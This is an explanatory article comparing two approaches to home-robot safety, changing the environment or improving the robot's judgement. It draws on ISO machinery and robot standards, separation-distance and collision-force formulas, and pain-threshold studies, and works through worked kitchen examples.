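# Safe general-purpose home robots: constraining the environment or improving the agent

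## What are the two ways to make a home robot safe?

A general-purpose home robot does many different chores in an ordinary home, such as loading a dishwasher, folding laundry, wiping counters and fetching a jumper from upstairs. The owner asks for a chore in plain words, and nobody writes a new program for it. Researchers often call this a generalist robot. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that takes in a task instruction and several kinds of sensor data, such as vision and touch, and acts to change the world. The paper's running example is a robot that helps at home with cooking, cleaning and repairs.

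A robot vacuum cleaner already roams the home unsupervised, but it does one job, is small and light, and has no hand that could pick up a knife. A factory arm can swing a load hard enough to kill someone, but it repeats the same few motions all day in a space engineers laid out around it, and traditionally a fence keeps people away. A general-purpose home robot needs some of the arm's strength and reach, but it must lift full pots, open ovens and carry scissors in rooms where people live.

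### From an instruction to a movement

Much of the recent progress towards such machines comes from foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. A foundation-model robot relies on them for perception, planning or movement. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes from a request to a motion. In a modular robot, one part of the software interprets camera images, another records where things are, a planner picks the next step (such as grasping the cup or driving to the sink), and a controller turns that step into motor commands. The motion changes the scene, and the process repeats with new images. A vision-language-action model instead takes the images and the instruction and outputs the movement more or less directly, using a mapping it learned in training.

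A vision-language-action model gives engineers less to inspect than a modular robot does. If a modular robot plans to put a pan on the left burner, an engineer can intercept the plan and check it before anything moves. In a vision-language-action model, any rule about pans and burners would be somewhere in the learned parameters, not in a separate line that an engineer could read. The training data are also lopsided because developers mostly record experts succeeding at a task, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Collecting examples of failures and dangerous situations could endanger people and robots.

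### Surroundings, agent and body

Suppose the robot is draining pasta while a two-year-old plays in the next room.

Constraining the environment means making the robot safe by changing its surroundings or equipping the people around it. For example, parents might fit a kitchen gate with a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens, or their child might wear a tag that triggers the same stop. Neither method requires the robot's software to recognize a child.

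Improving the agent leaves the doorway open and relies on the robot's ability to perceive, predict and choose. The robot has to notice the child, predict that the child will move towards the stove, and put the pot down at the back of the counter until the child has gone.

Factories also use a third measure, limiting the robot's body, which caps its force, speed, mass or hardness regardless of its software. A slow, padded arm with weak motors may bump into the child without injuring them, but the hot water in the pot could still scald the child if the robot spilled it.

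Sensors make it harder to separate constraining the environment from improving the agent, because both approaches can use them. In factories, a method called speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to slow or stop a robot before anyone comes too close, which counts as constraining the environment. If a camera used for this instead fed a model that predicts what a child will do next, that would count as improving the agent. In the first case, safety depends on an arrangement that someone can check before the robot starts, while in the second it depends on a judgement the software makes as the robot runs.

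### The order of preference in machinery safety

Machine designers already have a ranking of protective measures. It stands in ISO 12100, the basic machinery safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The published edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010). A revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), is still a draft, and the catalogue entry for the European version of ISO's draft gives April 2027 as its publication date. The designer first works out how the machine could hurt someone, then reduces the risk in three steps:

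1. Inherently safe design: the designer eliminates the hazard, or lowers the risk by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices.
2. Safeguarding: where design cannot do enough, the designer adds physical barriers, or devices such as a sensor that stops the machine.
3. Information for use: instructions and warnings deal with the risk that remains.

The order is based on experience of what goes wrong. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) says that features of the machine itself tend to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. The 2025 draft keeps that reasoning almost word for word. The 2010 edition also assumes that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures. ISO prefers measures that the designer builds in over measures that the user has to carry out.

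Limiting the robot's body ranks high in this scheme. ISO's draft lists low actuating force and limits on the mass or speed of moving parts among the forms of inherently safe design, so the weak, slow arm belongs to step one.

Constraining the environment belongs mostly to step two. A gate that stops the robot when it opens works like an interlocking guard. But ISO defines a guard as part of the machine, so a gate that the family buys and screws to the door frame counts as a user's safeguard, which ranks lower, as all user measures do. The tag is weaker still because somebody has to put it on the child every morning. Designers must allow for what the draft calls the "relatively low reliability" of protective equipment, skill and training compared with proven technical measures. They must also consider whether people will have a reason to defeat a safeguard, for example because it gets in the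 way of something else they want to do. Families will often have such a reason in the kitchen.

Improving the agent is harder to assign to a step. It arguably belongs in step one, since inherently safe design includes changes to a machine's "operating characteristics", and a robot that never carries boiling water past a toddler has safer characteristics than one that does. But the reason for ranking step one first does not apply here. A weak motor stays weak in an unfamiliar kitchen, whereas a learned model may act differently when the light changes, when the owner rewords a request, or after a software update.

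Step two allows a narrower use of a learned model. A model that only detects people and triggers a stop acts as a protective device. Its detection is then a safety function, a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so the designer has to show that dangerous failures are very rare. Detecting people and stopping is a small part of what improving the agent is meant to achieve. Other behaviors, such as waiting for the child to leave or choosing a different burner, are not protective devices in any ordinary sense.

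The revision makes it even harder to count a robot's judgement under step one, inherently safe design. The 2010 edition covers control systems under that step, but the draft moves those requirements to the section on safeguarding. The draft presents artificial intelligence largely as something that can go wrong. ISO lists its "unintended self-evolving behaviour" among the typical causes of hazardous machine behaviour, and gives an unacceptable rate of missed or false detections as an example. The revision doesn't forbid manufacturers to rely on a robot's judgement, but it leaves them no recognised step to cite for doing so.

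### Enveloping and the dishwasher

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made the best-known case for adapting the environment to the robot. Roboticists call the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach its "envelope", and Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, turned the word into a verb. To envelop is to build a space around a machine's limits so that the machine can succeed there. The standard example is the dishwasher. As Floridi (2019) writes in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, engineers put a simple machine inside a waterproof box with a door, which makes up for what the machine cannot do, rather than building a droid like C-3PO from *Star Wars* to scrub dishes at the sink.

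Floridi bases his argument on the difference between difficult and complex tasks. A difficult task, such as tying shoelaces, takes skill, while a complex one takes many steps of computation and a lot of memory. Machines are bad at difficult tasks and very good at complex ones, so Floridi argues that successful designs change the environment to turn difficult tasks into complex ones. He contrasts this approach with TEO, a humanoid robot from Carlos III University of Madrid that weighs about 80 kilograms, stands 1.8 metres tall and can iron a shirt if someone lays it on the board. One of its builders expected people to have robots like it at home. Floridi strongly doubted this and predicted box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed.

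Floridi asked what makes machines work, rather than what makes them safe. A dishwasher's box does both, because it holds the water on the plates and keeps hot spray and detergent away from hands. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, explicitly extends the idea to safety by treating an envelope as a condition for using an AI-powered machine acceptably. A humanoid at the sink would keep meeting situations that nobody had planned for. It might take an abrasive brush to a nonstick pan or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, with people in the room. Robbins argues that drawing an envelope requires knowing the machine's inputs, outputs, function, boundaries and training data. This is hard to do for a general-purpose robot, because its selling point is that its inputs and function stay open.

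Floridi's own writing gives two reasons not to simply favor constraining the environment. He describes a trade-off in which more capable machines need less enveloping, so his forecast depends on how capable the machines are, and in 2019 he was judging robots like TEO. He also worries that people may end up adapting to their machines. In a 2013 talk, published as Floridi (2015) in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined people building houses with round walls, and furniture on long legs, to suit a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Robbins accepts the worry and wants society to work out what envelope a machine would need before letting it in, so that people can still decide the changes aren't worth it. Having to keep children out of the kitchen while dinner is cooking, for example, would be a real burden.

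### What makes a home unstructured

The inside of a dishwasher and a factory cell are both structured, because someone has decided what goes in them and where. An ordinary home is unstructured. Its layout changes by the hour as people move chairs and leave school bags in the hall. Tsai and colleagues stress that the objects themselves also change, and that the contents of a cup, the material of a dish or the way two things touch can determine whether the next movement is safe. In their example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can complete the move without hitting anything and still drag the pitcher off the table.

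The people around the robot also differ. The ISO draft asks designers to consider people who are likely to know very little about a machine's hazards, including visitors and children. On a factory floor such people are exceptions, and a host can accompany them, but at home everyone present may fit that description. The person instructing the robot has had no operator training and may be a child.

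Pets get underfoot and can't read warnings, but both the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 and the draft exclude harm to domestic animals, along with damage to property. According to a note in the draft, the same risk assessment method would work for both. ISO 13482, a separate standard for personal-care robots, does cover animals and property where relevant, as Tsai and colleagues note.

The home also has no safety engineer. In a factory, someone can assess a robot in the place where it will work, and reassess it when the layout changes. A company that sells home robots has to assess them in advance, for many homes it will never see. Floridi thought an airport was controlled enough for a driverless shuttle but the country roads around his village were very unlikely ever to be, and most homes are more like those roads.

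### Contact hazards and hazards of the task

A home robot can hurt people in two broad ways. Contact hazards come from its body, which can strike someone, crush a finger against a drawer, or fall on somebody. Falling is a particular concern for a dynamically stable robot, which must keep its motors running to stay upright. Cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, may make it fall. Task hazards come from the chore, through heat, blades or chemicals. A robot with a gentle arm can still leave plastic on a stove. If told to clean the kitchen, it could mix bleach with ammonia, an example from Sinha and colleagues, and release toxic gas.

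Engineers have good tools for contact hazards because they can describe contact in terms of distance, speed and force. Sinha and colleagues describe traditional physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of unsafe physical states. Many task hazards are hard to define this way. To recognise that a blanket is in a dangerous place, for example, a robot has to know that the object beneath it is a heater. Researchers call avoiding this sort of harm semantic safety. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, and the harm may come late, when the blanket catches fire and the robot is already upstairs. Some hazards belong to both groups, such as a robot bumping into someone while carrying hot tea. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most concentrate on physical safety,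 in work on avoiding collisions, yielding on contact and coping with falls.

How much each measure helps depends on the mix of hazards. Limiting the robot's strength and speed greatly reduces the danger from contact, but it does almost nothing to stop the robot from draping a blanket over a heater, which a weak, slow arm can do as well as a strong one. Changes to the home, such as a lock on the bleach cupboard or a cut-off switch on the hob, can deal with some task hazards, but only those that somebody anticipated. For the rest, the household depends on the robot's judgement.

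## How do factories keep people away from moving robots?

Factories have constrained the environment around robots for decades. They traditionally enclose the robot and design every entrance so that entering stops it. Newer installations often replace part of the fence with sensors that track how close people are, but they still depend on stopping the robot in time.

### Inside a guarded cell

A robot arm that lifts metal parts off a conveyor and loads them into a cutting machine can reach a large volume around its base, most of which the job doesn't need. Engineers therefore use mechanical stops or monitored software limits to hold the arm to a smaller "restricted space". Around that they lay out a "safeguarded space", which nobody should be able to enter without stopping the robot. Both terms appear in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational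 Safety and Health Administration's manual for its inspectors.

A fixed fence closes off most of the perimeter. It has no electronics that can fail and, unlike a sensor, it can catch a part that slips out of the gripper. But workers have to get in to clear jams and change tools, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate must not start the robot again, because someone may still be inside. A worker has to check that the cell is empty and reset the system before the robot is restarted. OSHA describes a case where a service worker wiped a dirty reflector on a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

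Parts also have to enter and leave the cell. Where a fence would block them, engineers often install a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. Breaking a beam stops the robot, but a curtain doesn't hold anybody back, so it must stand far enough away for the arm to stop before the person gets there. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such devices, sets the distance with a short formula, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies to a robot cell:

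S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second (m/s) for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the time from when the beam is broken to when the robot stops. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before a beam detects it, so it is larger when the beams are further apart. If the robot stops 0.4 seconds after the beam is broken and the curtain can detect an object 30 millimetres across, the curtain must be 640 + 128 = 768 millimetres from the danger to protect someone walking in.

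A laser scanner does a similar job over an area of floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers cells where a scanner monitors an inner protective field and a warning field around it. The robot runs at its normal speed while both fields are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field. The motors can stay powered during this stop while the control system checks that the robot stays still, which engineers call a monitored standstill. According to OSHA, the robot may then resume without anyone pressing a button if sensors confirm that everyone has left.

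Unlike guards and sensors, an emergency stop depends on a person noticing trouble and pressing a button. Someone pinned by the arm may be unable to reach the button, so factories install emergency stops in addition to those other protections.

Some jobs require a person inside the cell with the power on, such as teaching the robot a new path. The worker switches the robot to manual mode, which limits it to 250 millimetres per second, and holds a three-position switch called an enabling device. The robot can move only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person might do either. According to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, a draft of the current robot standard applies this requirement to any portable control that can start a movement, including a smartphone or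 tablet.

Before maintenance, workers normally follow a procedure called lockout/tagout. They shut off electricity, compressed air and hydraulic pressure, and release or block any energy left in springs, capacitors or a raised arm. Each worker then puts a padlock and a tag on the power switch so that a colleague can't turn the machine back on while someone is working on it.

### Who does what

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has two parts because two businesses usually do the work. Part 1 applies to the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. The standard treats it as partly completed machinery, since an arm without a tool or a task can't be assessed as a finished machine. The manufacturer has to build in the safety functions and document how quickly and reliably they work.

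Part 2 covers integration. An integrator, often a specialist company, combines the arm with a gripper, workpieces, conveyors and safeguards to do a particular job. The integrator lists every task that people will perform in or near the cell, identifies the hazards of each, chooses protective measures and checks that they work. The list has to include occasional tasks, such as OSHA's example of a worker replacing a lamp above the robot.

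Before the first use, the integrator tests the finished cell on site and the employer verifies the tests. The employer then has to keep the cell in that condition, which involves repeating the stopping tests and checking that nobody has changed the safety settings. Inspectors can check the settings quickly by comparing checksums, short codes that the control system calculates from the settings. The employer also trains the workers, who should be able to show that they can do their jobs safely before they start. Cleaners and warehouse staff who may pass the fence need some training too.

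These roles can overlap. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that many factories buy the equipment and put it together themselves, often without realising that Part 2 then applies to them. She led the group that revised the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes cobots.

OSHA advises a separate risk assessment for each cell, even when two cells contain identical equipment. One robot may be close enough to a wall to pin someone against it, while an identical one is beside a busy walkway.

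### What changed in the 2025 standard

ISO replaced the 2011 edition of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the editions clause by clause. According to Nelson Shea, much of the revision spells out what careful readers had to infer from the old text. Part 1 used to require a few safety functions and now requires more than twenty. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027.

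Two of the new functions limit how long a robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. Every safe distance in a cell depends on those figures. With these functions, the robot's control system enforces the limit that the integrator used to calculate the distances. If a robot lacks the functions, the manufacturer has to measure its stopping performance at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of its maximum speed, load and extension.

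The revision also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms with a mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram load) and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. All other robots belong to Class II. Hartmann and colleagues report that the required performance level is b for Class I and the stricter d for Class II. This level grades how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. The 2011 edition required level d for all robots. Manufacturers who limit a robot's mass, force and speed can therefore use a less demanding control system, because a failure of a small, slow arm should do less harm.

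The old standard included little about people and robots sharing a space. ISO covered this in a separate technical specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved most of its requirements into the main standard. The formulas for keeping a safe distance are now binding, but the limits on force and pressure, which apply where the robot may touch people, remain in an annex for guidance.

Finally, the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that only an application can be "developed, verified, and validated" as collaborative. The application includes the arm, tool, workpiece and program, and any of these can make a gentle arm dangerous, for example when the tool is a scalpel. OSHA warns that even a robot that can lift only 3 kilograms may be part of a very dangerous application.

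### Keeping a calculated distance

A robot cell doesn't need a fence. Nelson Shea stresses that "cell" means only that the safeguards protect people, and sensors or the robot's own safety functions can provide that protection. One option, power and force limiting, allows contact within limits. Another, speed and separation monitoring, should stop the robot before it can touch anyone.

To do this, the control system needs to know the smallest safe gap at each moment. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

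S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The formula adds up everything that could reduce the distance between the person and the robot before the robot stops. Suppose they move towards each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
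| Sr | The robot's movement before it begins to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Ss | The robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a person can reach before the sensor detects the intrusion | Allowance | 0.20 m |
| Zd and Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.19 m |

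The factor of one half in the braking term comes from assuming that the robot slows at a steady rate, so its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. More than half of the total comes from the person's movement. Stopping the robot faster shortens both the distance it travels and the time the person has to walk toward it.

These terms remain valid under the current standard. Hartmann and colleagues found that ISO had carried the formulas over from the 2016 specification into a binding annex of Part 2. The walking speed comes from ISO 13855. Part 2 cites the 2010 edition of that standard, which ISO has since revised. The 2024 edition gives the general formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, with a minimum of 100 millimetres, according to Motion and Mechatronics. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, confirms that the walking speed is still 1.6 m/s, including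 for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone.

The 0.20 metres allowed for reach is the least certain number in the example. The light-curtain formula gives that figure for a curtain that can detect objects about 39 millimetres across, roughly the thickness of a small wrist. A scanner at ankle height detects legs, and a person leaning forward can reach much farther than 0.20 metres beyond their feet, so the robot would need a gap larger than 1.19 metres.

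### The same distance in a kitchen

Kitchen counters that face each other are commonly about 1 to 1.2 metres apart, so a robot working at one would be too close to almost anyone standing at the other to keep moving at 1 m/s.

Slowing the robot down shortens the required distance considerably. If it moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds, and the same formula gives about 0.61 metres. Even when the robot is barely moving, the distance is still about 0.46 metres, because the person covers 0.16 metres during the robot's reaction time and the allowances for reach and error add 0.30 metres. Anyone who comes closer than that would stop the robot completely. People in a small kitchen come that close whenever they reach past each other for a glass, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would spend much of the dinner hour standing still.

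How much working time a robot would lose to safety stops depends on how often people come near it. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the stop zone consists of spheres around each part of the arm. The control system recalculates them ten times a second, so they grow as the robot speeds up and shrink as it slows. Production took 11 per cent longer than it did without safety stops. The robot used learned software for its work, but the protection came from measured distances and a fixed formula, which shows that constraining the environment can also work for a robot that learns.

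Safety monitoring slowed the robot far more in a simulation by Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), reported in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. An arm moved objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds while a person, whose movements were replayed from a recording, moved around it. With conventional speed and separation monitoring, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. It completed 994 laps with a controller that predicted the gap from the person's measured acceleration and could steer the arm around them. This controller also made the arm stray from its planned path, which Parma and colleagues warn could make it hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. A second version limited the detours and cut the average path error by 63 per cent. A kitchen at dinner time is probably more like this test than like a production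 line where people only occasionally step in, and its shelves and cupboard doors leave little room for detours.

Engineers can also reduce the required gap by assuming that people move slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a robot speed of 0.3 m/s and a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s, because the workspace is small. With short reaction and stopping times, the required gap is about 0.35 metres. Using the standard walking speed would raise it to about 0.53 metres. Assuming half the normal walking speed may be fair for someone working at a bench, but not for a child coming through a kitchen door.

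Heat, heavy loads, worn parts, slippery floors and dirty sensors can also change how quickly a robot detects a person and stops. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the brakes weaken and the allowance for sensing error rises by 10 centimetres. The distance the robot must keep from people increases by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, with 0.70 metres of the increase due to the weaker brakes. A robot that keeps 2 metres away, which was enough before, is now 0.86 metres too close. Employers can catch these changes with periodic stopping tests, but a household would need the robot to test itself or someone to come and test it.

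### What the method presupposes

To safeguard a factory robot, the integrator can mark out fields on the floor because the robot's base, the walls and the entrances stay where they are. A home robot's danger zone moves with it from room to room. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* shows how a robot's movement complicates even a simple light curtain. A walking robot may approach the curtain from the inside while a person approaches from the outside, so the gap between them closes at their combined speed. The robot's stopping time also depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The paper therefore restricts the robot's route and speed, and presents the resulting safety distance as a worst-case bound rather than a certified value. Part 2 of ISO 10218 doesn't cover hazards from mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

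The method also requires somebody to assess the job before the robot starts. To show how jobs differ, ISO compares a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. An integrator knows which kind of load the robot will handle. A home robot might carry tissues and a pan of hot oil on the same day, in response to requests that nobody reviewed. If its maker set one fixed distance for every chore, that distance would have to be safe for the oil, so the robot would keep people farther away than necessary when it carried tissues.

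ISO also assumes that the standard will be used in workplaces that restrict public access and admit only "working adults". The distance formulas in ISO 13855 cover typical walking and reaching, but not running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). If a child ran towards the robot in the example at 3 m/s, the required distance would rise from 1.19 to 1.75 metres. Training would normally make up for part of this gap, since workers learn not to run near machinery or climb over barriers, but a two-year-old can't be trained this way.

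Part 2 of the ISO standard does not apply to consumer products, which it describes as "household use to which the public can have access", or to service robots that the public can approach. Hartmann and colleagues list the same exclusions for Part 1. Part 2 also excludes hazards that arise when non-working adults have access, and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. However, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), notes that the series' safety principles can be used for non-industrial robots too. A home-robot company could use the distance formula, but it would have to find its own values for a running child, a greasy sensor and a robot stopping on a loose rug.

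## When may a robot touch a person?

A robot that must keep a calculated distance from people can hardly work in a small kitchen. Under power and force limiting, a robot may bump into someone as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for the part of the body it hits.

The force limits depend on whether the person can move away. If an arm knocks against someone's shoulder in open space, the shoulder gives way and the contact ends almost at once. Engineers call this transient contact, or impact. If the arm presses a hand against a worktop, the hand is trapped and the force continues until the robot backs off. This is quasi-static contact, or clamping. Under ISO/TS 15066, a contact is transient if it lasts less than half a second (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). People tolerate a brief force better than a sustained one, so the impact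 limit is twice the clamping limit for most of the body, but not for the head and face.

### Force and pressure limits

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists contact limits for 29 points in 12 regions of the body. ISO/TS 15066 has the same values, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept them. The clamping force may reach 140 newtons (N) on a hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but only 65 N on the face. The pressure limits range from 110 N per square centimetre at the temple and jaw to 300 at the tip of the index finger.

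The robot has to stay within limits on both pressure and force. Pressure usually matters most for edges and tools, and force for broad or padded surfaces, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A padded arm might not hurt the skin but could still push hard enough to injure deeper tissue or knock someone over.

To check a robot, the integrator fixes a measuring device where the person would be and has the robot strike or squeeze it. A spring inside the device imitates the body, with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre for a hand and 25 for the softer chest. If the spring doesn't match the body region, the integrator has to convert the reading, and IFA, DGUV's research institute, publishes a table for this. If the force or pressure is too high, the integrator has to slow the robot down, reduce its force, or round and pad the part that makes contact. DGUV recommends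 yearly inspections because worn joints or a new program can change the forces.

The tester may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a safety function. If a robot's learned software normally moves the arm gently, the tester must switch that behaviour off or assume the worst the arm could do. The result therefore depends on the robot's body and protected controls, not on its learned software.

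### The pain experiments

The pressure limits are based on pain because researchers know little about the forces that cause slight injuries, and they can't ethically injure volunteers to find out. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) explains that pain normally starts before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the threshold as the point where a growing sense of pressure first becomes painful.

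Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, measured this pain threshold at the University of Mainz in 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men. A machine pressed a small probe against 29 points on each person's body with steadily increasing force. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the median threshold was 15 N at the jaw muscle and 58 N at the index fingertip of the weaker hand. At that fingertip, a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 N or less, while another tenth felt none until at least 102 N. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises.

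The pressure limits correspond to the third quartile of the Mainz results, so a robot pressing exactly at the limit would have hurt about three-quarters of the volunteers.

IFA reviewed 180 publications and chose force limits that it expected to be too low to cause even minor injury. Most of the limits were provisional when ISO published them, according to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has since run its own experiments.

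*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on 112 adult volunteers. The experimenters squeezed the volunteers with a hand-cranked probe and hit them with a pendulum, a little faster each time, until they felt pain. Sleep masks and headphones kept them from bracing themselves. The proposed limit for impacts is 390 N on the fingertip and 110 N on the breastbone. The ISO limit is 280 N for both.

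The low figure for the breastbone may partly reflect the straps and cushions that held people in place. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck 37 young men with a pendulum and left them free to recoil. With a rounded striking surface, the third quartile of pain thresholds for the upper arm was 272 N, compared with 115 N in the German tests and a limit of 300 N. Early research cited by Behrens and colleagues suggests that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the force that first causes pain. A 280 N blow to the chest would therefore hurt many people but probably not bruise them.

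The pressure limits may be too high for soft parts of the body. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz method with 11 people and a probe of the same shape. At the abdomen, the 90th percentile was 49 N per square centimetre, compared with 335 in the Mainz study. Park and colleagues measured thresholds in 90 Korean men, and their results were much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also measured how much clamping force 40 men in their twenties could bear. At the breastbone, where the ISO limit is 140 N, the third quartile was 50 N for the first pain and 246 N for the most they could stand. At the hip bone, the most they could stand was 178 N, slightly below the ISO limit of 180 N.

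None of these studies tested frail people in their eighties, whose skin tears and bones break more easily, or children. The researchers also screened out people with health problems that could affect the results, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to sick people. Healthy women are underrepresented too. All three Korean studies included only men, and Behrens and colleagues propose limits for a workforce they assume is 70 per cent male. In their statistical model, a man's pain threshold for a blunt blow to the breastbone is about 1.7 times a woman's.

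### From a force to a speed

An engineer who knows the force limit can calculate how fast the robot may be moving when it hits someone. ISO/TS 15066 uses this formula:

v = F / √(μk)

- v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F is the force limit for that part of the body, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre.
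- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective mass of the robot (m_R) with that of the body part (m_H): μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. A blow to the forearm, for example, also moves some of the upper arm.

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. The spring then stores an energy of ½μv². A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the formula.

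ISO estimates a robot's effective mass by adding the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts carrying a 2-kilogram pot has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, which makes μ about 0.57 and the permitted speed 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms, which makes μ about 9.2 and the permitted speed 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 m/s. The chest's limit is lower, even though the chest is softer than the hand, because it doesn't move out of the way as easily.

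The formula assumes that the body part can recoil. Zanella and colleagues argue that for clamping, engineers should treat the body part as immovable, so that μ equals the robot's effective mass, and use the lower clamping limit. The last column below applies their method to the same robot. The head's effective mass of 4.4 kilograms appears in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023).

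| Body part | Impact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Top speed if free to recoil | Top speed if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Forearm | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.19 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

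Clamping matters most for the hand, which people are also most likely to put between a robot and a drawer.

Researchers disagree about how cautious the formula is. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls it severely conservative, partly because using half the moving mass often overestimates the effective mass. The paper also objects that the formula assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing makes no difference, since the force peaks before the two separate. They agree that the mass estimate is often too high, but in some arm positions it is too low, which would let the robot move too fast.

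The choice of force limit can matter more than either objection. Using the 110 N limit proposed for the breastbone would lower the permitted speed for the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s.

The formula also works poorly for children. If an engineer replaced the chest's 40-kilogram mass with a toddler's 12 kilograms and changed nothing else, the permitted speed would rise to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. The formula would need force limits and stiffness values for toddlers, which the pain studies do not provide.

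### Safety without perception

Physically limiting the robot's body suits homes because it works even if the robot mistakes a child for a chair. The manufacturer can also measure the robot's impacts in a laboratory before selling it.

A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume it will hit the face, the most sensitive part. To avoid this problem in factories, DGUV tells designers to arrange the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. An arm on a workbench can stay below a standing worker's chin, but in a home no height is reliably free of faces, since toddlers stand level with the drawers, adults kneel to look into the oven and people sleep on the sofa.

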